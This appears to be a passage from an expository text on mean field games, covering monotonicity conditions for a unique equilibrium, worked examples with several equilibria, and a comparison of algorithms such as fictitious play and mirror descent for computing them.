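Even strong monotonicity can fail to give uniqueness when the equations have no smooth solution. Graber and Mészáros (2022), in *On monotonicity conditions for mean field games*, construct a game without noise in which the whole population starts at one point and the only cost besides effort is a final cost,

G(x, m) = φ(x) ∫ φ(y) m(y) dy.

Each person's final cost is φ at her own position times the average of φ over the crowd. For two crowds, the Lasry–Lions integral is the square of the difference between their averages of φ. It is zero only if the averages are equal, in which case each position has the same final cost under both crowds.

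For example, let φ(x) = 1 + e^(−x²), which is highest at 0, start everyone at 0 and set T = 2/3. Suppose the average of φ at the end is 1.5. Ending at y then costs 0.75y² in effort plus a final cost of 1.5(1 + e^(−y²)). The total is lowest where e^(−y²) = 1/2, at y = 0.83 or y = −0.83, and equals 2.77 there, compared with 3 for staying at 0. Since φ is 1.5 at both points, the average is 1.5 however the players split between them. Every split is therefore an equilibrium, including everyone going right and everyone going left.

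Monotonicity fixes the average of φ, so everyone's cost is the same in all these equilibria. It doesn't fix the density, because different densities produce the same average. The uniqueness proof fails because the whole population starts at 0, where the value function has a kink and therefore no slope to determine which way people go.

A local, strictly increasing crowding cost avoids this problem because two different densities can't produce the same cost at every place. Individuals may still be indifferent, as on the two beaches, but only one split makes them indifferent. In the example, adding a final cost γm(x) would make the final density unique. That density would be symmetric, because the mirror image of any equilibrium is also an equilibrium.

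Adding noise also removes the problem because it smooths the kink. Spreading out the crowd's starting positions removes it too, since in this game only people who start exactly at 0 are indifferent, and they would then make up a zero share of the population.

Ties like this are common without noise. Graber and Mészáros prove that if the final cost is bounded, continuous and not convex, and the horizon is long enough, some starting point has at least two best destinations. But a tie doesn't always produce several equilibria. In another of their examples, the people at one starting point are indifferent between two destinations, but the final cost depends on the average of a function that is higher at one destination than at the other, so only one split of the tied people produces the right average.

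### Uniqueness without Lasry–Lions monotonicity

The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the earlier example with two places, where the other crowd hurts twice as much, adding a bus fare of 5 to B makes the cost 2 − a at A and 6 + a at B. Everyone then goes to A whatever they expect others to do, so there is only one equilibrium. The condition still fails, because the fare cancels out of the Lasry–Lions sum and leaves it negative.

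For some costs, monotonicity is nearly necessary for uniqueness as well as sufficient. Bardi and Fischer study a running cost of αx times the crowd's average position and a final cost of βx times that average. They find a unique equilibrium if α > 0 and β ≥ 0, but several if α ≤ 0 and β < 0. They also prove uniqueness without monotonicity when the Hamiltonian is smooth enough and the horizon is short, or when the crowd's effect on costs is small enough. Smoothness is essential in these results. If players can move at no cost up to a speed limit, the Hamiltonian has a corner, and games in which players prefer to be near each other can have two equilibria over any horizon.

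The main alternative is displacement monotonicity. Instead of comparing two densities place by place, it compares two positions for each person. Let X₁ and X₂ be a person's positions in two crowds with distributions m₁ and m₂. A final cost G is displacement monotone if

E[(∇G(X₁, m₁) − ∇G(X₂, m₂))·(X₁ − X₂)] ≥ 0

for every way of pairing positions, where E is the average over people and ∇ is the slope in position. In other words, if everyone shifts, the slope of the cost must on average increase in the direction of the shift, which pushes people back.

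The uniqueness proof is short when effort costs ½|v|² per unit of time, there is no noise, and the crowd affects only the final cost. Each person then moves at the constant velocity v = −∇G(X, m), where X is her final position. In two equilibria with the same starting positions, her final positions differ by T(v₁ − v₂). Substituting both facts into the condition gives

−T E|v₁ − v₂|² ≥ 0,

so everyone moves identically in both.

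Suppose people want to end up partway between a monument at 0 and the centre of the crowd, with final cost ½(x − θM)², where M is the crowd's final average position and 0 < θ < 1. For two crowds with final averages M₁ and M₂, the Lasry–Lions integral is −θ(M₁ − M₂)², which is negative when the averages differ, so it can't be used to show uniqueness. The displacement expression is at least (1 − θ)(M₁ − M₂)², so there is still only one equilibrium. The crowd's final average position is then M₀/(1 + T(1 − θ)), where M₀ is the starting average.

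Conversely, Graber and Mészáros's φ game satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition but not displacement monotonicity. Displacement monotonicity requires the cost to be convex in position, which rules out two separate favourite spots and so ties between destinations. Graber and Mészáros add two more conditions, show that none of the four implies another, and conjecture that more exist. One of theirs is easy to use when the crowd affects players only through a single number. If, whenever the expected number rises, the number resulting from best responses rises by less, only one expected value can match the result.

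Mészáros and Osborne (2026), in *Numerical analysis of first-order mean field games under displacement monotonicity*, explain where each condition applies. Lasry–Lions monotonicity works for local costs, where Lions's version covers strict congestion, and for non-local costs that are separate from the cost of moving. Displacement monotonicity works only for non-local costs, but these may be mixed with the cost of moving. It is therefore the natural condition to try for walkers slowed by the average density around them. If it holds, there is only one equilibrium for any horizon and any starting distribution, even if everyone starts at one point.

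They also show how to obtain it. Take a final cost ½C|x|² + a(x)b̄, where b̄ is the crowd's average of some function b. It is displacement monotone if C is at least

(steepest change in a′) × (largest b) + (steepest slope of b) × (steepest slope of a).

Their example has a convex function a, but the calculation doesn't require convexity. For the φ game the bound is about 4.7, so adding the term ½ · 4.7x², which pulls players towards the centre, leaves only one equilibrium, with everyone at 0.

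Recent work extends these results to models in which agents respond to the others' movements as well as their positions, as when pedestrians mind being overtaken. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) proves that such games have at most one equilibrium under displacement conditions. *Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games* (2026) covers them under either a displacement condition or a Lasry–Lions condition.

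Displacement semi-monotonicity is a weaker condition that allows the expression to fall below zero by up to λE|X₁ − X₂|² for some constant λ. The short proof above still works if T is below 1/λ, because over a short horizon the effort of moving outweighs the shortfall. *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) notes that a Lasry–Lions monotone cost is automatically semi-monotone if its second derivative in position is bounded. The φ game fits this pattern, with λ equal to 4.7. The proof therefore gives uniqueness for T up to about 0.21, and direct calculation shows that everyone stays at 0 for T up to 0.25.

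### Testing a model

A modeller can work through the following checks, stopping at the first one that establishes uniqueness.

1. List everything that depends on the crowd: the cost of being in a place, the cost of moving, the final cost, and the rules of movement. If the crowd changes the rules of movement, as when traffic delays a driver, the basic theorem doesn't apply, and the model needs a result with explicit limits on that effect.
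2. If the crowd enters only through local costs of presence, check that they are strictly increasing over the whole range of densities, including low ones. A bar that is dull when nearly empty fails here. A running cost that is flat over some range is acceptable if the solutions are smooth.
3. For non-local costs, divide the space into cells and compute the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the increase in the cost at cell i per unit of extra share at cell j. Average the matrix with its transpose, and find its smallest eigenvalue among patterns that sum to zero. For the two places that harm each other, the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the pattern (1, −1) has eigenvalue −1. If the costs are non-linear, repeat this at many densities, since the cost is monotone only if no eigenvalue is negative at any of them.
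4. If density raises the cost of moving, check that α is at most 4(β − 1)/β. For other formulas, evaluate Lions's matrix over the densities and slopes that the model can reach.
5. If there is no noise, look for places where many people start together and have two equally good destinations. A cost that depends on the crowd only through a few averages may then leave the density undetermined.
6. If the Lasry–Lions test fails, try displacement monotonicity, which is promising when people have a single favourite spot and the pull towards it is strong. Otherwise, see whether the horizon is short enough or the crowd's effect weak enough for uniqueness.

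If every check fails, the model may still have only one equilibrium, but the modeller should run the computation from several very different starting guesses.

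## Recognising games with several equilibria

On the two beaches, the harm that people do one another also keeps the split in place. If a few extra people go to A, its cost rises, some of them do better at B, and the split returns to 75–25. Reversing the sign removes this correction, which is why the earlier game with −2m in place of 2m could leave the whole town at either beach. To see how strong the attraction must be for that, let a share m of the population lower the cost of a place by cm. A and B might be two markets, each more useful when more people trade there, with B still costing 1 to reach. With a share a at A,

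cost at A = −ca, cost at B = 1 − c(1 − a).

Having everyone at A is an equilibrium for any positive c. Having everyone at B is an equilibrium if c is at least 1, because the benefit of company then covers the fare. The costs at A and B are equal at a = 1/2 − 1/(2c), which lies between 0 and 1 when c is above 1. In the earlier case, c = 2, this gives a third equilibrium at a = 1/4. Everyone's cost is then −2 at a = 1, −0.5 at a = 1/4 and −1 at a = 0.

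At a = 1/4, nobody has a reason to move, but the balance is unstable. If another 1% of people go to A, the cost is −0.52 at A and −0.48 at B, so others follow until everyone is at A. A shift of the same size towards B sends everyone to B. Having everyone at A is stable, because if 1% of people leave, they face a cost of 0.98 at B instead of −1.98 at A and go back. The whole town can also get stuck at B, even though everyone would be better off at A, because a person who went to A alone would find nobody to trade with.

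If c is below 1, a = 1 is the only equilibrium. At c = 0.8, if everyone is at B, a person's cost is 0.2 there and 0 at the empty A, so she moves to A. The Lasry–Lions sum, −2c(a − a′)², is still negative, as in the earlier example with the high bus fare, but there are several equilibria only if the attraction is strong enough to outweigh the other differences between the places.

### Time to gather

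In a game over time, attraction also needs time to work, unless movement is free, as in the games of Bardi and Fischer with two equilibria over any horizon T. Their conditions, for games on a line, are:

- People can move at any velocity between a leftward and a rightward limit, at no cost.
- The crowd's starting average position is 0.
- When the crowd's average position is positive, costs never rise towards the right, and when it is negative, they never rise towards the left.
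- Whenever the average is not 0, the running cost or the final cost does depend on position.

If everyone goes right at full speed, the average is positive from the first instant. The right is then the better side, so going right at full speed is optimal. By symmetry, everyone going left at full speed is also an equilibrium.

Bardi and Fischer's uniqueness theorem for short horizons applies to noisy games and doesn't need a convex Hamiltonian. Besides the smoothness already mentioned, it requires a bounded starting density, a bound on how steep the value function or the Hamiltonian can be, and a running cost and a slope of the final cost that change at most in proportion to changes in the density. When movement is free, the best velocity jumps from one limit to the other as the slope of the value function changes sign. The examples also break other conditions of the theorem, so Bardi and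 Fischer can only guess that this jump destroys uniqueness.

One of their examples connects the two results. Moving at speed v, up to a maximum of 1, costs κv² per unit of time, and the final cost at x is −Mx, where M is the crowd's final average position. Each unit of distance towards the crowd's side is worth |M|, so the best speed is |M|/(2κ), or 1 if that is smaller. If the crowd starts with average 0, M has to satisfy

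|M| = T × min(|M|/(2κ), 1).

M = 0 is always an equilibrium. It is the only one if the horizon T is below 2κ, but if T is above 2κ, M = T and M = −T are equilibria too. The critical horizon 2κ shrinks to zero as the cost of movement does.

A game can have several equilibria even when the crowd starts off-centre. With κ = 1 and T = 3, a crowd whose average starts at 0.5 can end with an average of 3.5, −1 or −2.5. The equilibrium is unique only when the starting average is more than 1 from the centre.

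### Following the crowd between two places

*On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019) studies a game in which each player is at one of two places and incurs a cost per unit of time equal to the share of other players who are at the other place. Switching at rate α adds ½α² to this cost. Each player also switches at random at rate η, whatever she chooses, so η measures how strongly randomness breaks up a crowd, much as the noise ν does in continuous space.

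Let x be the lead of the first place, meaning its share minus the other's, and let y be how much lower the remaining cost is there. The equilibrium equations are

dx/dt = y − x|y| − 2ηx,

−dy/dt = x − ½y|y| − 2ηy, with y(T) = 0.

The threshold for several equilibria is η = 1/2, and the reason can be seen from a small constant lead x. Being in the majority saves x per unit of time, and chance erodes this advantage at rate 2η, so the total saving is x/(2η). People switch at a rate equal to what they gain, which adds about x/(2η) to the lead per unit of time, while chance removes 2ηx. The lead can grow only if 1/(2η) is more than 2η, that is, if η is below 1/2. Bayraktar and Zhang (2019), in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*, prove that for η of at least 1/2 there is exactly one equilibrium, whatever the horizon and the starting split.

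Below 1/2, the answer depends on the horizon. Hajek and Livesay show that, from an even start, staying evenly split is the only equilibrium up to

T = (π − arccos 2η)/√(1 − 4η²).

This horizon is 1.57 for η = 0 and 2.42 for η = 0.25, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1/2. Beyond it there are two more equilibria, in which one place gains a lead and keeps it. Another two appear each time T grows by a further π/√(1 − 4η²), so with η = 0 and T = 10 there are seven. In the equilibria that appear after the first extra pair, the majority changes sides at least once, only because everyone expects it to.

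Bayraktar and Zhang prove that the equilibrium is unique for every horizon if the starting lead is at least 1 − η² − η√(2 + η²). For η = 0.25 this threshold is 0.58, or a split of 79–21. For smaller leads, the number of equilibria grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

### Which equilibrium a finite population reaches

When the number of players is finite and each can see how many are at each place, the follow-the-crowd game has exactly one equilibrium. One can find it by working backward from T. At T nobody has a reason to switch, and just before T the best switching rates follow from the costs an instant later, for every possible number of players at each place. Players therefore don't have to guess the crowd's whole future path. In the mean-field game they respond to such a guess, and several guesses can be self-fulfilling.

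The equilibrium is unique because of this backward reasoning, not because the number of people is finite. In the one-shot game of the two markets with c = 2 and a hundred people, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to be at A, and also for everyone to be at B.

For η above zero, Hajek and Livesay prove that any path the finite games approach as the number of players grows is a mean-field equilibrium. They conjecture that it is a stable one, meaning that people return to it if they respond to a slightly wrong forecast, then to the result, and so on. At η = 0, each round of this process multiplies a small deviation from the even split by up to (2T/π)². The even split is therefore stable for T below π/2, which is also when it is the only equilibrium. In Hajek and Livesay's simulations with 400 players and an even start, the crowd went to one place or the other and did not follow the paths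 on which the majority changes sides. But some equilibria they expected to be unstable looked stable numerically, so the numerical evidence is mixed.

Bayraktar and Zhang settle the case η = 0 with an uneven start. In the finite game, players in the majority never choose to switch, so the majority stays in the same place. As the population grows, the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which the initial majority keeps growing. With η between 0 and 1/2, the majority can change sides by chance, and their proof no longer works. From an even start, they expect each place to gain the majority with probability one half, which would make the limit random.

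Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) had already proved a similar result in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, for a game without chance moves where other people's positions affect a player's cost only at the end. That final cost is the share of people at the other place minus the share at the player's own. There are three equilibria from an even start once T exceeds 1/2, and from any start once T exceeds 2. If 75% of people start at A and T = 2, solving the equations gives final shares at A of 97%, 41% or 12%. As the number of players grows, the finite games approach the 97% equilibrium, because the majority again stays put.

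This game has an energy, equal to the total cost of switching minus half the square of the final lead. All three equilibria are stationary points of the energy, with values of −0.34, 0.03 and −0.02, and the finite games select the one with the lowest energy. The selected equilibrium need not be the one people would like best. Cecchin and colleagues point to another game, by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, in which the selected equilibria don't have the lowest cost.

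*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) extends the energy rule to a family of games, in any number of dimensions, in which the crowd affects costs only through its average position. Cecchin and Dianetti prove that every limit of the finite equilibria minimises the energy. For almost every starting average there is only one minimiser, so the finite games converge to it. In symmetric examples with several minimisers, the limit is one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. Previously, such convergence was known in only two games with several equilibria. The rule remains a conjecture for potential games in general.

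A finite game can also have equilibria that its mean-field limit lacks. *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium* (Graber, 2025) gives an example in which the cost jumps as the crowd's average position crosses zero. Suppose that 50 people start at 2 and 50 at −1, moving at speed v costs ½v² per unit of time, and the game lasts one unit of time. Each person also has a final cost equal to her position x if the average of the others ends up below zero, and no final cost otherwise. Everyone moving left by 1 is an equilibrium, because the average is then negative, and so is everyone staying put, because the average is then positive. In a third equilibrium, the people at 2 move to 1 and the others stay at −1. The positions then sum to zero, so each person on the right faces a negative average of the others, which makes moving best for her, and each person on the left faces a positive one, which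 makes staying best. This third equilibrium doesn't approach any mean-field equilibrium as the population grows, which is possible only because the cost is discontinuous.

Graber proposes adding a little noise to everyone's movement and keeping the equilibria that remain as the noise vanishes. He regards any such rule as a modelling choice, so a modeller who uses one should say which.

### Pleasant until full

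The bar that is dull when nearly empty mixes attraction and aversion. Suppose that staying at home costs nothing and that going there when a share m of the town is present costs

10(m − 0.2)(m − 0.8).

Going to the bar costs 1.6 when it is empty, −0.9 when half the town is there, and 1.6 again when everyone comes. An empty bar is an equilibrium, and so is attendance of 20% or 80%, where going out and staying in cost the same. The equilibrium at 20% is unstable because an extra visitor makes the bar more attractive. At 80% an extra visitor makes it less attractive, so attendance returns to 80%.

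With two options, the number of equilibria depends on how the cost of the first minus the cost of the second changes with the share *a* who choose the first. If this gap never falls as *a* rises and isn't flat at zero, there is one equilibrium. Any equilibrium inside a range where the gap falls is unstable, and there are others on either side of it.

Whether a game has several equilibria depends on the gap between the two places' costs, not on either cost alone. Suppose that everyone must choose between two identical bars, each costing 10(m − s)², where m is the share of people there and s is the most comfortable share. As more people choose the first bar, its cost minus the other's rises at the constant rate 20(1 − 2s). If s = 0.3, each bar is dull when nearly empty, but the gap always rises and the even split is the only equilibrium. If s = 0.7, the gap always falls, and everyone ends up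 in one bar or the other. The gap can also fall when nobody benefits from company, as in the earlier example where a crowd in either place raises the other's cost more than its own.

For a local cost in continuous space, the function to check is g itself, and noise can compensate for a range where g decreases. In long-run games with discounting, noise in effect adds a logarithmic cost with slope ρν/m, which is steepest at low densities, where meeting places are dull. The bar's cost, as a function of local density, has slope 20m − 10. If ρν is at least 1.25, the sum of the two slopes is never negative and the equilibrium is unique.

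Differences between people have a similar effect. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (Nutz, 2016) models a bank run in which depositors earn interest while they stay but lose everything if the bank fails before they leave. Each depositor adds c times the share of depositors who have already left to her private estimate of the failure rate, and she leaves when the total reaches the interest rate.

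Suppose the estimates are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and rise over time. If c is below 1, there is one equilibrium, in which imitation multiplies the share who would leave on their own by 1/(1 − c). With c = 0.5, 10% becomes 20%, and with c = 0.9, 10% becomes 100%. If c is 1 or more, the only equilibrium is for everyone to leave at the start, so strong imitation does not always create several equilibria.

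Several equilibria can exist when estimates cluster. Nutz shows that an equilibrium is locally unique if c times the density of estimates, taken at the estimate where a depositor is undecided about leaving, is not 1. If this product is below 1 at every estimate, there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the interest rate is 1, c = 0.5, and 10% of depositors have estimates between 0.2 and 0.3, 80% between 0.6 and 0.8, and 10% between 1.1 and 1.2. The density in the middle group is 4, so the product there is 2. There are equilibria in which 10%, 70% and 90% of depositors leave. When every estimate has risen by 0.15, the equilibrium at 10% disappears, and any further rise leaves only equilibria in which at least 90% leave.

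### Signs in a computed model

A jump like this after a small change in a parameter is one sign that a model has several equilibria, because a unique equilibrium changes continuously when costs change smoothly. In the bar example, the equilibrium can jump when the trip there becomes more expensive.

| Cost of the trip | Unstable share | Busy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
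| 0.8 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | none | none |

As the cost of the trip rises, attendance falls gradually to 50% and then drops to zero. Making the trip free again doesn't bring people back, because an empty bar still costs 1.6. A modeller can test for this by raising a parameter in small steps and then lowering it again, starting each computation from the previous answer. If the results on the way up and the way down differ, there are several equilibria.

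Different results from different starting guesses also indicate several equilibria, provided that each computation reached an equilibrium and did not stop too early. In the bar model, a starting guess of 15% leads to an empty bar and a guess of 25% leads to a busy one. Getting the same result from every guess is weaker evidence of a single equilibrium, since the guesses may all lie on the same side of an unstable equilibrium.

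The most conclusive sign of several equilibria is a lopsided solution to a symmetric problem. If two places are identical and the computed equilibrium puts 70% of people at one of them, swapping the places gives another equilibrium, so there are at least two. An even split doesn't rule out other equilibria, because a program that starts from an exactly even guess may stay there even if the even split is unstable. It is therefore worth running the model again from a guess of 51–49.

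## Computing the equilibrium and testing the model

Comparing runs from different starting guesses is informative only if each run has reached an equilibrium. A simple way to compute an equilibrium is to guess a density, find everyone's best response to it, use the resulting density as the next guess, and repeat. In the two-beach game, this never converges. From an even split, everyone goes to A, then everyone to B, then everyone to A again, even though the game has exactly one equilibrium, at a = 3/4.

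The cause is the jump in the best response at 3/4. *Bench-MFG* proves that such jumps are hard to avoid in models with finitely many states and actions. Suppose each density has exactly one best policy (a rule for choosing a move in each state), and that this policy changes continuously with the density. There are only finitely many policies without randomness, and a continuous change cannot jump from one to another, so the best policy must be the same for every density. The usual guarantee for repeated best response requires each round to shrink the error, so it applies to few games other than those in which the crowd never changes anyone's choice.

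### Averaging past responses

Fictitious play responds to the average of all past responses instead of the latest one. On the two beaches, the first response is a = 1 and the second is a = 0, so the average is 1/2. At 1/2, beach A has the lower cost, so the next response is a = 1 and the average rises to 2/3. The response is a = 1 again, which brings the average to 3/4, where both beaches have a cost of 1.5 and nobody can gain by moving.

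Exploitability measures progress towards equilibrium. It is the average cost of current behaviour minus the lowest cost one agent could achieve against the same crowd, so it is zero exactly at equilibrium. If a is below 3/4, the people at B could each save 3 − 4a by moving, so exploitability is (1 − a)(3 − 4a). If a is above 3/4, it is a(4a − 3). Under fictitious play, exploitability falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.11 and then 0, whereas under repeated best response it alternates between 1 and 3.

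A program may continue after reaching the equilibrium. If it always chooses A in a tie, the average moves from 3/4 to 4/5, 2/3, 5/7 and back to 3/4, and then keeps moving around 3/4. The overshoots shrink because the new response in round n has a weight of 1/n. Exploitability just after an overshoot falls from 0.16 in round 5 to 0.007 in round 101.

Monotonicity explains why this works in general. Let m be the average so far, b a best response to it, and F(x, m) the cost of being at x. The exploitability is

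φ = Σ F(x, m)(m(x) − b(x)).

Imagine the rounds following one another so quickly that time t is continuous. The average then moves towards b at the rate (b − m)/t, which changes φ in two ways. At unchanged costs, people are moving to cheaper places, and this lowers φ at the rate φ/t. The costs also change as people move. Writing ΔF(x) for the rate at which the cost at x rises as the crowd shifts from m towards b, the two effects add up to

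dφ/dt = −(1/t) [φ + Σ ΔF(x)(b(x) − m(x))].

(The best response may change too, but switching from one best response to another has no immediate effect on the lowest available cost.) The sum is the Lasry–Lions sum for a small shift of the crowd, so it is nonnegative under monotonicity. Costs in places that gain people rise relative to costs in places that lose them, which reduces the incentive to move. Therefore φ falls at least as fast as 1/t.

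*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) proves this 1/t rate for games over several periods. It requires that the crowd affect costs through a term separate from the cost of moving, which excludes strict congestion, and that the crowd not affect the rules of movement. The proof also covers shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a storm over the beach. Programs run the algorithm in separate rounds, and for that version the paper only conjectures a slower rate, 1/√t. One more correct digit takes ten times as many rounds at the rate 1/t and a hundred times as many at 1/√t.

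Their experimental results look closer to the faster rate. In one experiment, people start evenly spread over 100 positions around a circular beach and have 15 steps to get near a bar at one of the positions. The crowding cost is logarithmic. Exploitability fell like 1/t when the program computed best responses exactly, and more slowly when it had to estimate them by trial and error.

The answer is the average of the responses, not the last one, which on the two beaches is always "everyone to A" or "everyone to B". In a game over time, averaging two policies means weighting each one, at every state, by the number of people it brings there. If 10% of the population reached a corner in one round and all turned left, and 30% reached it in another and all turned right, the averaged policy turns right there with probability 3/4, whereas an unweighted average would give 1/2.

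Multiplying all costs by ten also multiplies exploitability by ten, so Perrin and colleagues suggest judging it against a reference, such as its initial value. A small exploitability also does not guarantee an accurate density. Suppose two equally attractive beaches each have a crowding cost of 0.01m, where m is the share of people on that beach. If everyone is on one beach, exploitability is only 0.01, but the equilibrium is an even split.

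### Mirror descent

Computing a full best response in every round is slow in a large model, and throwing the whole population at it is what causes the jumps. Online mirror descent avoids both. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the crowd forward under the current policy to get the density at every time.
2. Working backward from T, compute what each possible move would cost an agent who then carried on with the current policy.
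3. Multiply these costs by a step size and add them to a running total for each move.
4. Set the new policy so that the probability of each move is proportional to e to the power of minus its total.

Moves that have had low costs over many rounds become more likely, but a single round can't reverse the whole population's choice unless the step size is large. In the two-beach example, starting from an even split with a step size of 0.5, the share at A goes 0.50, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71, 0.73, approaching 0.75. With a step size of 4, it swings between 0.98, 0.57, 0.96 and 0.45 and never settles.

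The largest workable step size shrinks as people's dislike of crowds grows. Close to the equilibrium, the two-beach iteration converges if the step size is below about 2.7 when the crowding cost is 2m, but this limit drops to 0.2 when the cost is 20m. The same thing happens in a larger model that Guo and Laurière tested, where people in a concert room of 15 by 15 cells move for 20 time steps towards two attractive spots, with a logarithmic crowding cost. After 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, mirror descent had the lowest exploitability of all the methods, 0.0077 when people moved exactly as they chose and 0.00075 when random pushes disturbed them. With ten times the weight on crowding, the same step size failed badly. A step size of 0.01 did better, ending at 0.66 without pushes and 0.48 with them. Fictitious play, which has no step size to choose, ended at 0.17 with pushes.

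Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, proved that the continuous-time version converges to the equilibrium if the game is strictly monotone, but they gave no rate. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game*, supplied rates for the actual algorithm in monotone games where agents may also weight one another according to a network. After T rounds, the distance to equilibrium falls like 1/T if the costs and rules of movement are known, and like T^(−1/4) if agents observe only the costs of their own actions. At the second rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many rounds. Both results apply to the current policy, not an average of past ones.

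These rates are for a slightly different game, in which Dong and colleagues reward agents for choosing at random. In the two-beach example, giving this reward a weight of 0.1 moves the equilibrium from 0.75 to about 0.73. A smaller weight gives a smaller error.

### Minimising the energy, and which method to use

If the game has an energy, as most games with an increasing cost of presence do, the modeller can minimise it directly. One standard algorithm, the Frank–Wolfe method, repeatedly computes the slope of the energy at the current density, finds the density that would minimise the energy if that slope stayed constant, and moves part of the way there. The slope of the energy with respect to the share of players at a place is the cost of being there, so finding that density is a best response. Fictitious play is therefore the same algorithm with step size 1/n at iteration n, as Guo and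 Laurière point out.

If we know the energy, we can choose a better step. On the two beaches, the best response to an even split is a = 1, and the energy between 1/2 and 1 is lowest at 3/4, so a single step finds the equilibrium. A model with many places takes more steps, but we can at least use the energy to check whether each one has helped.

Direct minimisation suits games with a crowding cost g(m) or a hard limit on density. For monotone games without an energy, such as the one in which the crowd at B harms people at A but not the reverse, fictitious play is the safer start because it needs no tuning. Mirror descent is worth tuning when the model is large. Perolat and colleagues simulated the evacuation of a 20-storey building with 8 billion combinations of position and time. Mirror descent lowered exploitability faster than fictitious play and needed 0.21 terabytes of memory instead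 of 0.42.

Neither method is guaranteed to work when density affects how people move or when people prefer crowds. In the earlier game with two markets, averaging only slows the crowd's drift away from the unstable equilibrium. Guo and Laurière show the same for other ways of softening the response, so these methods find only stable equilibria.

To look for several equilibria, Guo and Laurière turn the game into a different optimisation problem, whose solutions are the equilibria even if the game has no energy. Descent on this problem is guaranteed to work only if it starts near a solution. They tested it on a game with at least three equilibria, starting from 20 random points within a distance of 0.05 of each one. Between 65% and 75% of these runs ended nearest to the equilibrium they started near. When the starting points were within a distance of 1, only 25% to 45% of the runs ended nearest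 to the intended equilibrium.

### A comparison of eight methods

*Bench-MFG* compares eight algorithms on eight small stationary games and on groups of randomly generated games. The algorithms include repeated best response, fictitious play, mirror descent and a new method, particle swarm optimisation, which keeps many candidate policies and moves each towards the best found so far. On the eight named games, all algorithms start from the same policy, and the charts show each algorithm's results with its best settings. This favours algorithms that need careful tuning, especially mirror descent.

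The crowd-averse game has a beach with seven positions and a bar in the middle. In each period, a person's cost is 2 for moving one position, plus 5 times the squared distance to the bar, plus 5 times the share of people at her position. These weights make the game a mild test of crowding. Leaving aside the cost of moving, being next to the bar costs at least 5 and being at the bar costs at most 5, even if everyone is there, so nobody prefers the neighbouring position. Crowding matters only when chance has pushed someone away from the bar and she must decide whether returning is worth the moving cost of 2. *Bench-MFG* also runs the game with a weight of 40 on crowding and 3 on distance, and warns that such changes can greatly affect how hard an equilibrium is to find.

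In the two-bar game, where crowds attract, the crowd term has weight 60 and the distance term has weight 15. Mirror descent and particle swarm optimisation reached different equilibria. Exploitability is zero at both, so it cannot be used to tell them apart, and *Bench-MFG* recommends plotting the density as well.

The random games show how much the ranking depends on the model. The table gives the average final exploitability over ten games of each kind, with the standard deviation.

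| Method | 5 states, 5 actions | 25 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

Particle swarm optimisation is best in the small games and worst in the larger ones. With 400 states, its exploitability was about 5.3 after 432 seconds, whereas repeated best response and fictitious play fell below 0.001 within 274 seconds. The small and larger games differ not only in size but also in how the crowd enters the costs and movements.

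Repeated best response failed on two beaches, so its success in the larger games is surprising. A likely reason is that the random effects of a crowd spread over 25 states largely cancel, so the crowd rarely changes anyone's best move. These games have random interactions and are not generally crowd-averse, so the convergence proof for mirror descent does not cover them, and the results are weak evidence about which method is best for a beach or a station. *Bench-MFG* advises trying repeated best response first, because it is simple and a model in which it works needs nothing more elaborate, and the results support this advice. Fictitious play also converged in several games that are not monotone, where no theorem guarantees convergence.

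### From the continuum back to N people

An accurately computed mean-field equilibrium may still poorly predict the behavior of a real group, which has a finite number of members. The opening example looked at how much one person could gain by deviating while everyone else used the mean-field policy. A stricter test is to solve the finite game and compare the two solutions.

On the two beaches, suppose that N people each go to A with probability p and that each person's own presence counts towards the crowd. Setting the two expected costs equal gives

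p = 3/4 + 1/(4(N − 1)),

and everyone's expected cost is 1.5 + 1/N. With 10 people, p is 0.78 and the cost is 1.6. With 100 people, they are 0.7525 and 1.51. The error in the average prediction therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

The outcome on a particular day is less predictable. The standard deviation of the share at A is about 13 percentage points with 10 people, 4 with 100 and 0.4 with 10,000. It shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so a modeller with data on a small crowd should compare the model with the average over many days.

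Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions proved a general result of this kind in a 2019 book. For games with noise, a finite horizon and smooth monotone costs, the costs in the N-player equilibrium differ from the mean-field ones by at most a constant divided by N, on average over the players. This holds even though each player in the finite game can see where all the others are. Monotonicity matters because it leaves only one equilibrium to converge to. Without it, the finite games may converge to one of several equilibria, as in the follow-the-crowd games.

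Convergence can fail if the game never ends and people can react to one another. Suppose each person on a beach decides every day whether to play a radio. Playing it is worth 1 to its owner, and everyone loses 2 times the share of people playing. In the mean-field game, one radio doesn't change the share, so everyone plays and has a net loss of 1 a day. The game satisfies the monotonicity condition, and this is its only equilibrium.

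With N people there is another equilibrium. Everyone stays silent until somebody plays, and from the next day on everyone plays forever. If people weight each day's costs at 90% of the previous day's, breaking the silence gains less than 1 today and costs 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 in total, so nobody does it. This remains an equilibrium for any N above 2 and never approaches the mean-field equilibrium. It requires everyone to notice a single radio, even among a million people, which is why many approximation results, including Guo and Laurière's, consider only strategies that depend on time and the player's own state.

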